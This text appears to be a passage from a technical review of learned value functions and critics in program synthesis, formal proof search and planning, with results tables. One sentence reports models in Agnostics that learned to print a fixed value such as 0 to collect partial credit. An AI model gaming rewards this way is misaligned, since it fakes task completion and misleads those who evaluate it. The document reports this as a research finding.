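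The researchers added this method to PROSE, Microsoft's existing synthesis system, and tested it on 73 real customer tasks with one example each. It got 50 right, compared with 49 for PROSE alone, while exploring about half as many branches. On tasks that took PROSE at least half a second, it was 1.67 times as fast. But the researchers chose this version of the method because it did best on the test tasks. On a separate set of validation tasks, it got 63.8% right, compared with 70.2% for PROSE, and was only 1.13 times as fast.

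Some errors occurred because the network treated punctuation in the output as a sign that the program should join several pieces of text. In one task the correct program simply copied a number with a decimal point, but the search never looked at that branch. A more accurate network took so long to run that it cancelled out the time saved.

The method also relies heavily on hand-written rules. For every operation in the language, PROSE has a rule that determines what each part must produce. If joining two strings must give "Y.L", for example, the first string can be "Y" or "Y." and the second must supply the rest. The learned estimate only chooses among the subproblems that these rules create.

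### Useful values and known targets

BUSTLE, a system from 2020, also builds programs from the inside out, but its predictions are about individual values. It runs small expressions and builds larger ones from their results. A model estimates how likely each value is to be part of a solution, and the search puts off using values with low estimates. In the task with Yann LeCunn, "Y" is a promising value and "nn" is not. Whether a value is part of a solution is a general question, but the model's input consists of answers to a fixed list of questions about the values, such as whether the desired output contains a given string. People wrote that list with text editing in mind.

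Muhlgay, Herzig and Berant (2018), in *Value-based Search in Execution Space for Mapping Instructions to Programs*, estimated the chance of success only during training. Their task was to turn a series of English instructions, such as to move the man in the yellow hat, into a program. The training data contained the situation before and after the instructions but no programs, so the system had to search for programs to learn from. The search scored each state by adding the policy's probability of reaching it to a critic's estimate of the chance of success from there. The critic's input included the target situation, which the policy's input did not.

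The search also merged programs with the same effect. For example, if the man in the yellow hat is also the man in the red shirt, either description leads to the same state. Muhlgay and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table shows, for each of three domains, the percentage of five-instruction validation problems that the trained policy solved without the critic's help.

| Search during training | Scene | Alchemy | Tangram |
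|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 3.8 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
| With merging | 4.0 | 28.2 | 12.7 |
| With the critic | 3.4 | 72.8 | 42.8 |
| With both | 22.6 | 75.2 | 44.2 |

The critic accounts for nearly all of the improvement in Alchemy and Tangram. In Scene, where far more programs have the same effect, it helped only in combination with merging, and results varied widely between runs. The critic's estimates were off by 0.15 to 0.2 on average, and by about 0.3 for the most promising states, which it tended to underrate. The search could still use these estimates because it only had to rank the states.

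Muhlgay and colleagues also tried giving the target to a second policy and training the first on the programs the second found. This did worse than ordinary beam search in all three domains. They suspected that the second policy learned to reach the target while ignoring the instructions. The critic avoided this problem because it estimated how well the original policy would do.

As in the other systems, researchers had to design a way to run unfinished programs. Here, the instruction language puts each operation after its arguments, so the computer can run any initial part of a program from left to right.

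### From unfinished programs to faulty drafts

Language models can now write a whole program, run the tests and repair what fails. The partial solution in such a search is usually a complete program with faults, and the subproblem is to fix them. *ARIADNE* (2026), for example, runs Monte Carlo tree search over whole drafts and scores each one mainly by its measured correctness. This method is convenient because any draft can be run, but test results can be misleading, as with the two formulas above.

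Process reward models, which score a solution step by step, have been less successful for code than for mathematics. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, attribute this to noisy labels from a few rollouts and to code's lack of obvious steps, since treating every line as a step can produce hundreds. They asked the language model to divide its program into functions and treated each function as a step. They also adjusted the noisy labels so that a scorer trained on them would better predict which finished programs passed their tests.

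With OpenAI's o4-mini, they generated eight programs for each of 131 problems and chose the one with the highest average score. This solved 80.9% of the problems, compared with 79.4% (two fewer problems) for a scorer that judged only whole programs and 77.1% for the model alone. The method chose only among finished programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores could guide a search. The comparison didn't include methods that run tests.

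Other work uses the term "process reward" without scoring individual steps. The process reward in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores an agent's work only after the agent has finished. Rewarding partial success can also go wrong. In *Agnostics* (2025), models that received 20% credit for programs that ran but gave wrong answers learned to ignore the problem and print a fixed value such as 0.

*Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTriage, a system for choosing among program repairs and the closest recent counterpart to Saunders's query. When a program fails its tests, a language model diagnoses the fault and describes up to three possible edits without carrying them out. A much smaller model reads the test output, the diagnosis and each proposed edit, then predicts the probability that a fix will take one revision, two, three, four or more. If the training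 data shows no fix within two revisions, the label is "more than two" instead of "unsolvable", as suggested earlier for failures caused by a limited budget.

CodeTriage scores an edit by averaging the chance of a fix within one revision, within two, and so on up to the limit. Suppose three revisions remain. Edit A has a 30% chance of working at the first revision and no chance later, so its score is 0.3. Edit B has a 60% chance, but only at the third revision, so its score is (0 + 0 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.2. CodeTriage therefore tries A first. In validation tests, ranking edits by this score took 11.79 revisions on average, compared with 12.23 when ranking by the total chance of a fix. The difference is small, but it directly confirms that the branch most likely to succeed isn't always the best one to try first.

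On 5,001 faulty programs that the repair model could fix, CodeTriage needed an average of 11.54 revisions, compared with 14.59 for AB-MCTS, a tree search guided by test results, and 16.54 for choosing edits at random. It generated only 12% less text than the alternative that generated the least. The advantage was smaller still when Sharony and colleagues used the same scorer with 11 other repair models and included the programs that could not be fixed. With up to 16 revisions, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of the problems, and the best alternative solved 83.8%.

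CodeTriage needs much less domain engineering than the earlier systems. Its scorer reads ordinary text and four simple numbers, such as program length and the share of tests passed, and nobody had to redesign the programming language. Training the scorer without the text of the test output, diagnosis and edit descriptions raised the cost by 45%. But all the experiments used short Python problems, so they don't show how well the scorer would do in another language or on a large codebase.

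### What the estimates add at equal cost

Whether a learned estimate is still worth the compute seems to depend on whether the search can run the tests that decide success. When it can, simple methods are hard to beat. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 600,000 tokens for each of 40 contest problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The problems have no known perfect answer, and programs earn points for quality.

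| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate programs, never revised | 96 | 1,426 |
| Evolution with an archive of earlier programs | 27 | 1,402 |
| One program, revised throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| A fresh start after every six drafts | 54 | 1,560 |

Revising programs and regularly starting again did best. The evolutionary method put archived programs in every prompt, so each new program cost more. In a further test, the simple method with fresh starts got 1,563 points, and AB-MCTS, which uses earlier scores to decide whether to revise a program or write a new one, got 1,562.

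Counting tokens has also changed other results. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repairing a program with writing new ones, using four language models. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens and solved at least as many problems with every model except the smallest. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) redid comparisons between evolutionary search and independent sampling, using the same number of tokens for each. It also reran the candidate programs, which removed a fivefold headline result on one task.

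None of these comparisons included a learned estimate. CodeTriage beat AB-MCTS, but Sharony and colleagues made every method start from the same faulty program and didn't allow fresh starts. Their results show that a learned estimate can choose repairs better than test scores alone, but not that it beats simple repair with restarts when both use the same number of tokens.

The benefit is clearer when the deciding tests are hidden. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tried to predict which unfinished attempts by a coding agent would succeed on 500 real software problems. A language model compares several attempts at the same problem, writes a checklist suited to them and scores each one. It also receives lessons from earlier attempts at other problems in the set. The agent then continues the most promising attempts. The results with the model Nemotron 3 Ultra were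 as follows:

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt chosen at random | 58.6% | 3.15 million |
| Checklist after 20 steps | 64.8% | 3.96 million |
| Checklist after 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.14 million |
| Best checklist for eight finished attempts | 63.4% | 25.95 million |
| Eight finished attempts, chosen by the hidden tests | 76.2% | 25.19 million |

The early checklist raised the share of problems solved by 6.2 percentage points over a single attempt, using about a quarter more tokens. The token count leaves out the work of collecting the lessons, which a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had summarised from attempts with known results. The judgements were also fairly rough. In a related training experiment, the scores ranked two attempts in the same order as the tests 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

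A conventional value function did much worse in the same comparison. Its developers had used other agents' attempts to train it to predict success from unfinished work. With Nemotron, its choices solved between 57.8% and 60.4% of the problems, depending on when they were made. With a second model, Qwen 3.6 27B, they solved between 63.4% and 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for random choices. Yao and colleagues attribute such weak results to differences between the agents, as one would expect if the value function had learned how likely its original agents were to succeed.

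## Evidence from proof search

Formal proof is the cleanest setting for testing whether a learned estimate helps a search, because it avoids two problems that programs have. A faulty program can pass its tests, and most unfinished programs won't run until someone designs a way to run them.

### Goals, tactics and the kernel

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a goal is a statement to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic is a command that turns a goal into zero or more new goals, and proving all of these proves the original. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of proving that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. A tactic for induction on k leaves two goals. The first, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, follows directly from the assumption that n ≤ m. The second is to show that n + k ≤ m + k implies n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1.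 A library theorem removes the 1 from both sides, which leaves n + k ≤ m + k, already an assumption. The proof state is the list of unproved goals, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

Tactics are complicated programs and sometimes produce invalid proofs. The kernel, a much smaller program, checks the result against the rules of the logic, so a search can't succeed with an invalid proof that a weaker test might accept.

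Partial proofs also suit a success estimate unusually well. After each tactic, the proof assistant lists what is left to prove, and, as with SAT, each open goal is a problem of the same kind as the original. A model that can estimate whether a theorem can be proved can therefore do the same for a goal at any depth. Goals that share an undetermined value, like the number n that had to be both even and odd, are an exception, so provers keep them together in one state.

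Proof search is harder than chess or Go in two ways. First, a tactic can contain any formula, so there is no list of legal moves, and a language model has to propose a few tactics for the estimate to rank. Second, Lample and colleagues point out that a poor move in chess doesn't necessarily lose the game, whereas tactics often leave goals that are impossible to prove, and a search can waste much of its budget on them. An estimate that recognised those goals should help a lot.

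### Predicting whether a goal gets proved

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes GPT-f, a prover for Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution. GPT-f's basic search had no value function and instead extended goals in order of the combined probability that its policy assigned to the tactics leading to them.

To train a value function, Polu and Sutskever ran this search on theorems from the training set and labelled every goal it visited according to whether the search had proved it. They trained the model to predict these labels, then repeated the process with the new value function guiding the search. When one tactic left several goals, GPT-f multiplied the predictions for those goals.

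The test used about 1,000 theorems that the model hadn't trained on. Each theorem got four searches, each expanding up to 128 goals with 32 sampled tactics per goal. The table shows the percentage proved after two rounds. In both columns, the policy had also trained on the newly found proofs.

| Model size | Policy only | Policy and value function |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 38.3 | 40.7 |
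| 700 million parameters | 43.2 | 47.2 |

Giving the larger model eight searches per theorem instead of four raised its result by 4.0 points, so the value function helped about as much as doubling the number of searches.

GPT-f's labels count some provable goals as failures. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, acknowledge this weakness in their successor to GPT-f, which worked in Lean. They also changed the target from whether the search proved a goal to how long its proof was. The model assigns probabilities to 11 categories: one for goals the search never proved, one for proofs of more than 20 steps, and nine for shorter proofs. The goal's value is the probability-weighted average of these categories, scaled from 0 (unproved) to 1 (a very short proof).

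This value combines the probability of a proof with the remaining work. A goal with an even chance of having either a very short proof or no proof gets 0.5, and so does a goal that certainly has a proof of about a dozen steps. The ratio of probability to remaining work would rank the two goals differently, but the new target at least takes some account of that work.

Switching to the proof-length target made little difference. With one search per theorem, the prover solved 56.3% of held-out theorems from Lean's mathematical library, compared with 55.6% using the old target. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems that has since become a standard test for provers, it solved 28.5% with the new target and 28.3% with the old. One likely reason is that a search is most likely to prove goals with short proofs within its budget, so the two targets rank most goals alike.

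Transfer to new kinds of problem was a bigger weakness. Polu and colleagues compared value-guided search with an earlier model that ranked goals by the policy's probabilities. On library theorems, the result rose from 46.7% to 56.3%, although part of that gain came from extra training of the policy. On miniF2F, it rose only from 28.4% to 28.5%. They concluded that a value function trained on library proofs had limited use on competition problems. Results on miniF2F improved after several more rounds of search and training on the library.

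### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's search to proofs. AlphaZero follows a single path down the tree, but a proof must settle every goal that a tactic leaves, so HyperTree Proof Search selects a whole partial proof in each round. It starts from the theorem, picks one tactic for each goal, and follows all the goals that tactic produces. It then extends the open goals at the bottom, uses a critic to estimate the chance of proving each new one, and multiplies the estimates as it passes them back up the tree.

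The critic trains on the same searches. Its target is 1 for proved goals and 0 for goals where every sampled tactic failed. For a goal that the search visited often but left unresolved, the target is the search's average estimate for that goal's best tactic. Lample and colleagues also tested a "hard" version, which gave 1 to proved goals and 0 to everything else, and a version with no critic, which scored every open goal 0.5. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

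| Test | No critic | Hard targets | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation | 64.8 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| Metamath, test | 52.2 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Equations | 65.6 | 63.1 | 78.1 |

Equations is a simplified proving system that Lample and colleagues built. Its test consists of 160 identities, such as formulas for sin(4x), and the table counts those the system proved at least once during training. At first the model has seen only random theorems that are much easier, so it fails on many goals that have proofs. Hard targets label all those goals as hopeless, which probably explains why they did worse than no critic. The bias should be strongest against goals with long proofs, and one identity that the system eventually proved took 117 steps.

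Even without a critic, the search prefers partial proofs with fewer open goals, because it assigns each goal 0.5 and multiplies these values, giving 0.25 for two goals and 0.125 for three. The critic's gain of four to 12 points is therefore over a search that already counts open goals. Better ranking accounts for only part of this gain, because the policy keeps training on the proofs that the search finds, and a better search supplies better training data.

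### AlphaProof and the number of steps left

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied this kind of search to olympiad problems. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver medallist's score. Each tactic in AlphaProof earns a reward of −1, according to the class slides *Alphaproof and the IMO* by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, so its value output predicts the number of steps left rather than a probability.

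More search helped AlphaProof far more in number theory than in combinatorics. On number theory problems from past olympiads, it solved 38.6% with two minutes of computing time per problem on Google's AI chips and 61.3% with 12 hours. In combinatorics, the same increase raised the share solved only from 11.2% to 13.5%. These figures don't separate the effect of the value estimate from that of the policy.

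In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on a much smaller open system inspired by AlphaProof. Its model has 1.7 billion parameters and predicts both the next tactic and the number of steps left. To choose a tactic, the search gives each one a score of 0.99^n, where n is the predicted number of steps left after it, and adds a bonus based on the policy, as AlphaZero does. Five steps left gives a score of 0.95, and 20 steps gives 0.82. When a tactic leaves several separate goals, the search uses the predicted number of steps for the hardest one and works on the harder goals first.

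The system solved 195 of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set, with 32 attempts per problem and up to 8,192 rounds of search per attempt. It solved 193 when every predicted value was fixed at zero. On those 193, the value estimate shortened the average proof from 17.4 steps to 16.5.

This gain is tiny partly because the budget was large. With only 512 rounds per attempt, the full system already solved 188 problems, so better guidance could add little at 8,192 rounds. Wang and colleagues didn't test the smaller budgets without the value estimate. They also removed the estimate only at test time, so the policy had already trained on proofs found with its help.

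Another possible reason is the training data. In reinforcement learning, the value estimate was trained only on states from successful proofs, so it had no examples of dead ends. GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search also trained on failures and gained more. The planning heuristics that learned distances from solved paths also lacked examples of dead ends.

The prover uses a separate model to pick eight library theorems to show the policy at each state. In a second experiment, replacing that model with a rule-based selector, without retraining the policy, cut the number of problems solved from 195 to 185 with one selector and 165 with another. For this prover, the choice of which theorems to show the policy had a much larger effect than the estimate of how far each state was from a proof.

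Counting steps also had the side effect of teaching the model to pack several operations into one step. During training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2 on the problems that every version solved, but the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean took more than three times as long to run it. Wang and colleagues suggest including running time in the cost, which would bring the estimate closer to the actual work of a search.

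### Searching for a disproof

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a prover that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. One language model with more than 200 billion parameters serves as both policy and value function. The search keeps a range of plausible values for every tactic and every goal, and narrows each range as it collects results. It chooses the tactic whose range has the highest upper end, since one successful tactic is enough. Among the goals that the tactic leaves, it chooses the one whose range has the lowest lower end, since all of them must be proved. If one goal has a range of 0.85 to 0.95 and another has 0.4 to 0.8, the search works on the second. This follows the rule of attempting the required subproblems most likely to fail first, but without adjusting for the effort each one takes.

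Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of any goal that stands alone. If a goal says that every number with some property is even, the search can look for an odd one. Finding one proves the goal false, so the search can drop every branch that depends on proving that goal.

Disproofs also improve the training data. Unlike a search that runs out of budget, a disproof gives a negative label that stays correct however good the solver becomes. Aristotle's value function trains on proved states, nearby states that the search disproved, and some that it failed to settle after significant effort. The last group can still contain provable states, but requiring significant effort should make them less common.

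The Harmonic Team don't report how Aristotle performs without the value function. Aristotle's olympiad result also depended on an informal reasoning system, which drafted proofs, divided them into lemmas and revised the list after each failed attempt, and on retraining the model between attempts on its own searches for the problem at hand. The retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model hadn't solved with the same search budget.

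### Judging failed drafts

Two systems from 2026 apply estimates to whole proofs that Lean has rejected. In *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose language model fills every role without further training. It first writes five proofs of each theorem. If all five fail, the system keeps the steps before the first error in each, and the goal that Lean reports at that point becomes a state in a search tree. A critic, the same language model with a different prompt, estimates the probability of finishing the proof from each new state within a few steps.

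The critic also estimates how likely the search is to prove the whole theorem. Theorems with an estimate below 0.1 get two expansions instead of ten, with six new attempts per expansion. These are the combined results for two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on the miniF2F theorems that were still open at that point.

| Critic's estimate | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 52 | 3 (6%) |
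| 0.1 to 0.3 | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| 0.6 or more | 31 | 25 (81%) |

The estimates separate hopeless theorems from the rest very well, though they are too low in the middle of the range. Two other feedback methods spent their full budgets on the theorems in the first row and proved no more than two of them with either model, so the reduced budget probably doesn't explain most of the failures there.

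Even so, the critic didn't increase the number of proofs. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the full system proved 212 of the 244 theorems, and the system without a critic proved 213. With GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 202 and 207. The critic instead lowered the cost of the search phase, from $1.08 to $0.77 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and from $1.72 to $1.36 with GPT-6 Luna. The five extra theorems that GPT-6 Luna proved without the critic therefore cost about seven cents each, compared with an average of under three cents for the proofs the full system found by search.

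These searches involved little choice between branches. Successful searches took about 1.5 expansions on average, and removing the tree changed the number of proofs by only two. The critic was mainly useful for recognising hard problems, which is what the usual accuracy scores for success predictors tend to measure.

Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained a value function to choose which failed proof to repair. At each step, their search can either write a new proof from scratch or revise any earlier attempt using Lean's error messages. They used pairwise comparisons to train the value function to score later drafts above earlier ones on paths that ended in a proof, and to score starting afresh above any draft that never led to a proof.

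A program normally can't use pairwise scores to decide when to give up, but the second kind of comparison partly solves this problem. Starting afresh has its own score, so the program can abandon a draft when starting afresh scores higher than the draft. It still can't determine when to abandon the theorem. The program picks each option at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's score, so it never rules out a draft completely.

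Li and colleagues compared this with choosing uniformly at random from the same options. The table shows the number of problems solved using Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The last column gives results for a version of that model trained only to write new proofs.

| Test | Attempts | Value function | Random choice | New proofs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (244 problems) | 64 | 212 | 206 | 207 |
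| MathOlympiadBench (360) | 64 | 124 | 109 | 45 |
| PutnamBench (660) | 64 | 63 | 63 | 28 |
| PutnamBench (660) | 256 | 110 | 104 | 44 |

Most of the improvement came from learning to repair proofs. The value function added up to a further 15 problems and took less than 0.1% of the running time, so even a small gain was worthwhile. With Kimina, a smaller prover, the value function raised the PutnamBench result from 21 to 25 at 256 attempts.

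Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because it starts afresh less often as the list of drafts grows, only about six times in 256 attempts on average. A fixed schedule of fresh starts did well in the program-writing experiments, but Li and colleagues didn't test one here.

### Provers without a learned value function

Some strong provers search without a separate estimate of whether a subproblem can be solved. The best-known example is BFS-Prover, a best-first system for Lean from 2025. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) describes this kind of search, which scores a state by the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the steps leading to it. Using the product instead would penalise long proofs. For example, ten steps with probability 0.8 each have a product of 0.11, while two steps with probability 0.5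 each have a product of 0.25. The geometric means are 0.8 and 0.5, so the search tries the longer path first.

Unlike Levin tree search, this rule has no guarantee. In the earlier example of an endless chain whose first step has probability 1/2 and whose later steps are certain, the geometric mean rises towards 1 as the search goes deeper, so the search never leaves the chain. Yet the rule works in practice. In results that Wang and colleagues collected, the second version of BFS-Prover solved 82.4% of miniF2F with a 7-billion-parameter model, while InternLM2.5-StepProver, which is the same size and uses a learned critic, solved 63.8%. The two differ in training and number of attempts, so the comparison shows only that a prover can do well without a critic.

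Ousherovitch and Tewari looked for improvement in the policy. Ordinary training puts equal weight on raising the log-probability of every step in a known proof. A search tries many tactics, so it gains almost nothing when a likely step becomes likelier. Their simplest alternative assumes that the search divides its budget evenly, giving each step of the proof K tries, and maximises the product over all steps of

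1 − (1 − p)^K

where p is the policy's probability for the correct tactic. If a four-step proof has a budget of 256 tries, K is 64. A tactic with probability 0.1 will then almost certainly turn up, so it gets less than 1% of its usual weight in training. A tactic with probability 0.01 turns up only 47% of the time, and it keeps 72% of its weight.

They also derived training rules for particular searches. The table gives the percentage of 458 Lean theorems proved with 256 tries.

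| Search | Ordinary training | Trained for that search | Trained for the budget only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 21.2 | 26.6 | 25.1 |
| Best-first search | 23.8 | 25.1 | 26.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 20.3 | 22.5 | 25.1 |

The differences for best-first search are within the margin of error here. In a second experiment with the same number of tries, the model trained for best-first search proved 6.9 percentage points more of the 407 theorems on which both runs finished than the model with ordinary training. These gains are about as large as the value function's gain in GPT-f, and they require no second prediction during the search. All the theorems had known proofs of two to five steps, which give a search few chances to follow a wrong path. Ousherovitch and Tewari also didn't include a learned value function in the comparison, so using both improvements together might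 help more than using either alone.

A more radical alternative is to write the whole proof at once, often after a long stretch of informal reasoning, and then check it with Lean. Wang and colleagues collected results for several provers that do this, each with 32 attempts per problem. On miniF2F, Pythagoras-Prover solved 86.1% with 4 billion parameters, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 84.6% with 8 billion. Their own step-by-step system, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, solved 79.9%, which was 3.3 percentage points more than a whole-proof model of the same size. But each of the step-by-step system's attempts is a search of up to 8,192 rounds, while each of the whole-proof model's attempts is a single proof, so the comparison doesn't show which approach uses computation more efficiently.

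The strongest step-by-step and whole-proof systems also perform about equally well. The Harmonic Team note that Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs and revises them until Lean accepts one, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad, as Aristotle did. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached that level, with proofs in ordinary language that human judges marked. In the previous two years, step-by-step and whole-proof systems had alternated in the lead on other theorem-proving benchmarks.

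*HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines whole-proof writing with decomposition and uses no numerical estimates. A specialised prover tries four times to prove a theorem. If all four attempts fail, a general language model splits the theorem into subgoals, and the system repeats the process on each subgoal, down to a fixed depth. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, the system solved 99.2% of miniF2F and 462 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench.

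After the prover has failed four times on a subgoal, HILBERT has the general model judge whether the subgoal is correct and provable. If the model judges that it is not, HILBERT revises the decomposition. Varambally and colleagues put the attempts first because the specialised prover takes fewer resources to run than the general model, and because a finished proof shows that the subgoal is provable. When attempting a subproblem takes fewer resources than estimating whether it can be solved, a search does better to attempt it.

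## Evidence from planning

In program synthesis and proof search, the main alternatives to a learned estimate were hand-written rules and the policy's own probabilities. In automated planning, a planner can also compute a useful heuristic directly from the problem description, without training or a domain expert's help. This makes planning the hardest test of a learned estimate.

### Planning tasks and dead ends

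A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of facts, such as that a truck is in Paris. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the planner can use it, and effects, which add or delete facts. Driving from Paris to London requires the truck to be in Paris, adds the fact that it is in London and deletes the fact that it is in Paris. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes every fact in the goal true.

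Tasks with the same actions and kinds of objects form a domain. Most of the experiments below use domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, where the test tasks are generally much larger than the training tasks. In one of them, Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way corridor to a gate and has to tighten the nuts there. Spanners lie along the corridor, and each can tighten only one nut. A worker who walks past a spanner that the job requires can't go back for it, so the task has reached a dead end, even if the worker can still do many things.

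According to *The FF Planning System* (2011), deciding whether a planning task contains any dead ends is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as SAT.

### Ignoring what actions undo

The planner FF bases its heuristic on delete relaxation, which treats actions as if they never delete facts. A truck that drives from Paris to London is then in both cities. Because facts never stop being true, FF never has to repeat or undo a step, so it can quickly find a plan for the simplified task. It uses the number of actions in this relaxed plan to estimate the distance to the goal.

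Suppose a Spanner corridor has three places, with one spanner at the start, one in the middle, and two loose nuts at the gate. The shortest real plan has six actions: pick up, walk, pick up, walk, tighten, tighten. In the relaxed task a used spanner stays usable, so one spanner is enough for both nuts, and the estimate is five actions.

| State | FF's estimate | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|
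| At the start | 5 | 6 |
| After picking up the first spanner | 4 | 5 |
| After walking to the middle without it | 4 | No plan exists |

The heuristic gives the dead end the same score as the correct move. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes a similar failure at an airport, where two planes move towards each other on a track with no way to turn round. In the relaxed task the space between them stays free, so they can pass through each other.

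Despite such failures, these heuristics are strong. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) compared 19 existing heuristics that need only the task description, using greedy best-first search on 720 competition tasks. Unguided search solved 116 tasks and FF solved 350. The best of the 19, which computes the relaxed cost of each part of the goal separately and adds the results, solved 352. A heuristic that only counts the unmet parts of the goal solved 334.

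None of these heuristics learns from data or contains any knowledge about trucks or spanners. They are therefore an alternative to both learned estimates and hand-written rules for each domain. A learned estimate also has to beat what a planner can compute from the task description alone.

### DeepCubeA and the Rubik's cube

The best-known early success for a learned planning heuristic is DeepCubeA, from 2019. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 states and only one of them is solved, so a program that makes random moves will almost never solve it. DeepCubeA started from the solved cube, scrambled it by various numbers of moves, and trained a neural network to predict how many moves each scrambled cube was from the solution. The training label for each cube was one more than the network's lowest estimate for the 12 cubes a single move away. The estimates became accurate first for cubes near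 the solution, then for cubes farther away.

Estimating cost-to-go matters here because every scrambled cube has a solution. The estimated probability that a solution exists would be 1 for every cube, so it couldn't guide the search.

DeepCubeA solved every cube in its test set and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Even with the network, finding short solutions took a lot of search. In tests of different settings, solutions averaged 59 moves when the search generated about 7,000 states per cube and 21 moves when it generated 5.6 million. With new training, the same method also solved Sokoban and sliding-tile puzzles with up to 48 tiles.

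Whether this replaced domain knowledge depends on what one wants from the solver. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018), which describes DeepCubeA's predecessor, compared it with Kociemba's solver, a program based on the mathematics of the cube. Kociemba's solver took less than a second per cube, while the learned system took a median of ten minutes. A third program, by Richard Korf, guarantees the shortest solution. According to *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021), Korf's program uses pattern databases, which are tables of minimum distances for parts of the puzzle. It needed more than six days for one of the 2018 test cubes. DeepCubeA was a great improvement on its predecessor, but the cube is an easy test in one respect, since any move can be reversed and there are therefore no dead ends.

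### From small tasks to large ones

A network with a fixed-size input can't handle a puzzle with more pieces than it was built for. Graph neural networks avoid this limit. A program can turn a planning state into a graph with a node for each object and each fact, and edges linking each fact to the objects it mentions. The network stores a list of numbers at each node and updates it several times using the lists at neighbouring nodes. The update rule is the same at every node, so one network can process five objects or 500.

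*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) describes such a network, trained with a procedure close to the one Saunders proposed in 2018. The program alternates between search and training, and works mostly on tasks it can solve but not yet efficiently. In Blocksworld, where an arm rearranges stacks one block at a time, the program trained on tasks with fewer than 30 blocks. It then solved tasks with 488 blocks without search, by following its own ratings.

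This is the clearest evidence so far that an estimate learned on small problems can work on much larger ones, but the result depends on the domain. In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can block their own way, the same procedure never learned to solve all the training tasks.

A cheaper method drops the neural network. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024), in *Return to Tradition*, used the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, which dates from 1968 and works as follows:

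1. Give each node of the graph a colour for its type, such as "object" or "goal not yet achieved".
2. Replace each node's colour with a new one that stands for its old colour together with the colours of its neighbours. Do this four times.
3. Count how often each colour has appeared.
4. Predict the remaining distance from these counts with a simple statistical model.

In Blocksworld, for example, one colour marks blocks that are correctly on the table and have the right block on top. The models took under 15 seconds to train on shortest plans for small tasks. The best model solved 502 of the 900 competition tasks. FF solved 430, and three versions of graph neural networks solved between 365 and 413. LAMA, a planner that combines several automatic heuristics with other search techniques, solved 557.

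### States that look identical

Chen and colleagues prove that graph neural networks and the colouring method can distinguish exactly the same pairs of planning tasks, and they give two tasks that neither method can tell apart, however much it is trained. Their example can be pictured as two towns, A and B, with the goal of having a paved road from A to B and another from B to A. The only action is to pave an existing road. In the first task, roads run in both directions between the towns, so two actions are enough. In the second, each town has only a loop road that leads back to itself, so the task is impossible.

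The algorithm cannot tell the towns apart, because every town in both tasks has one road out, one road in, and a goal of each kind. All the colour counts match, so any model that uses them must give both tasks the same estimate, although one can be solved in two steps and the other cannot be solved at all.

*Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024) turns this into a general condition. A graph network can represent the true distances for a set of states exactly when the colouring distinguishes every pair of states whose distances differ. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) had found that its networks learned perfect policies in the domains where the theory predicted they would, and failed in domains that required more complex features. However, *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (2025) shows that the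 theory somewhat overestimated this type of network, which can't compute some of the features that earlier work had attributed to it.

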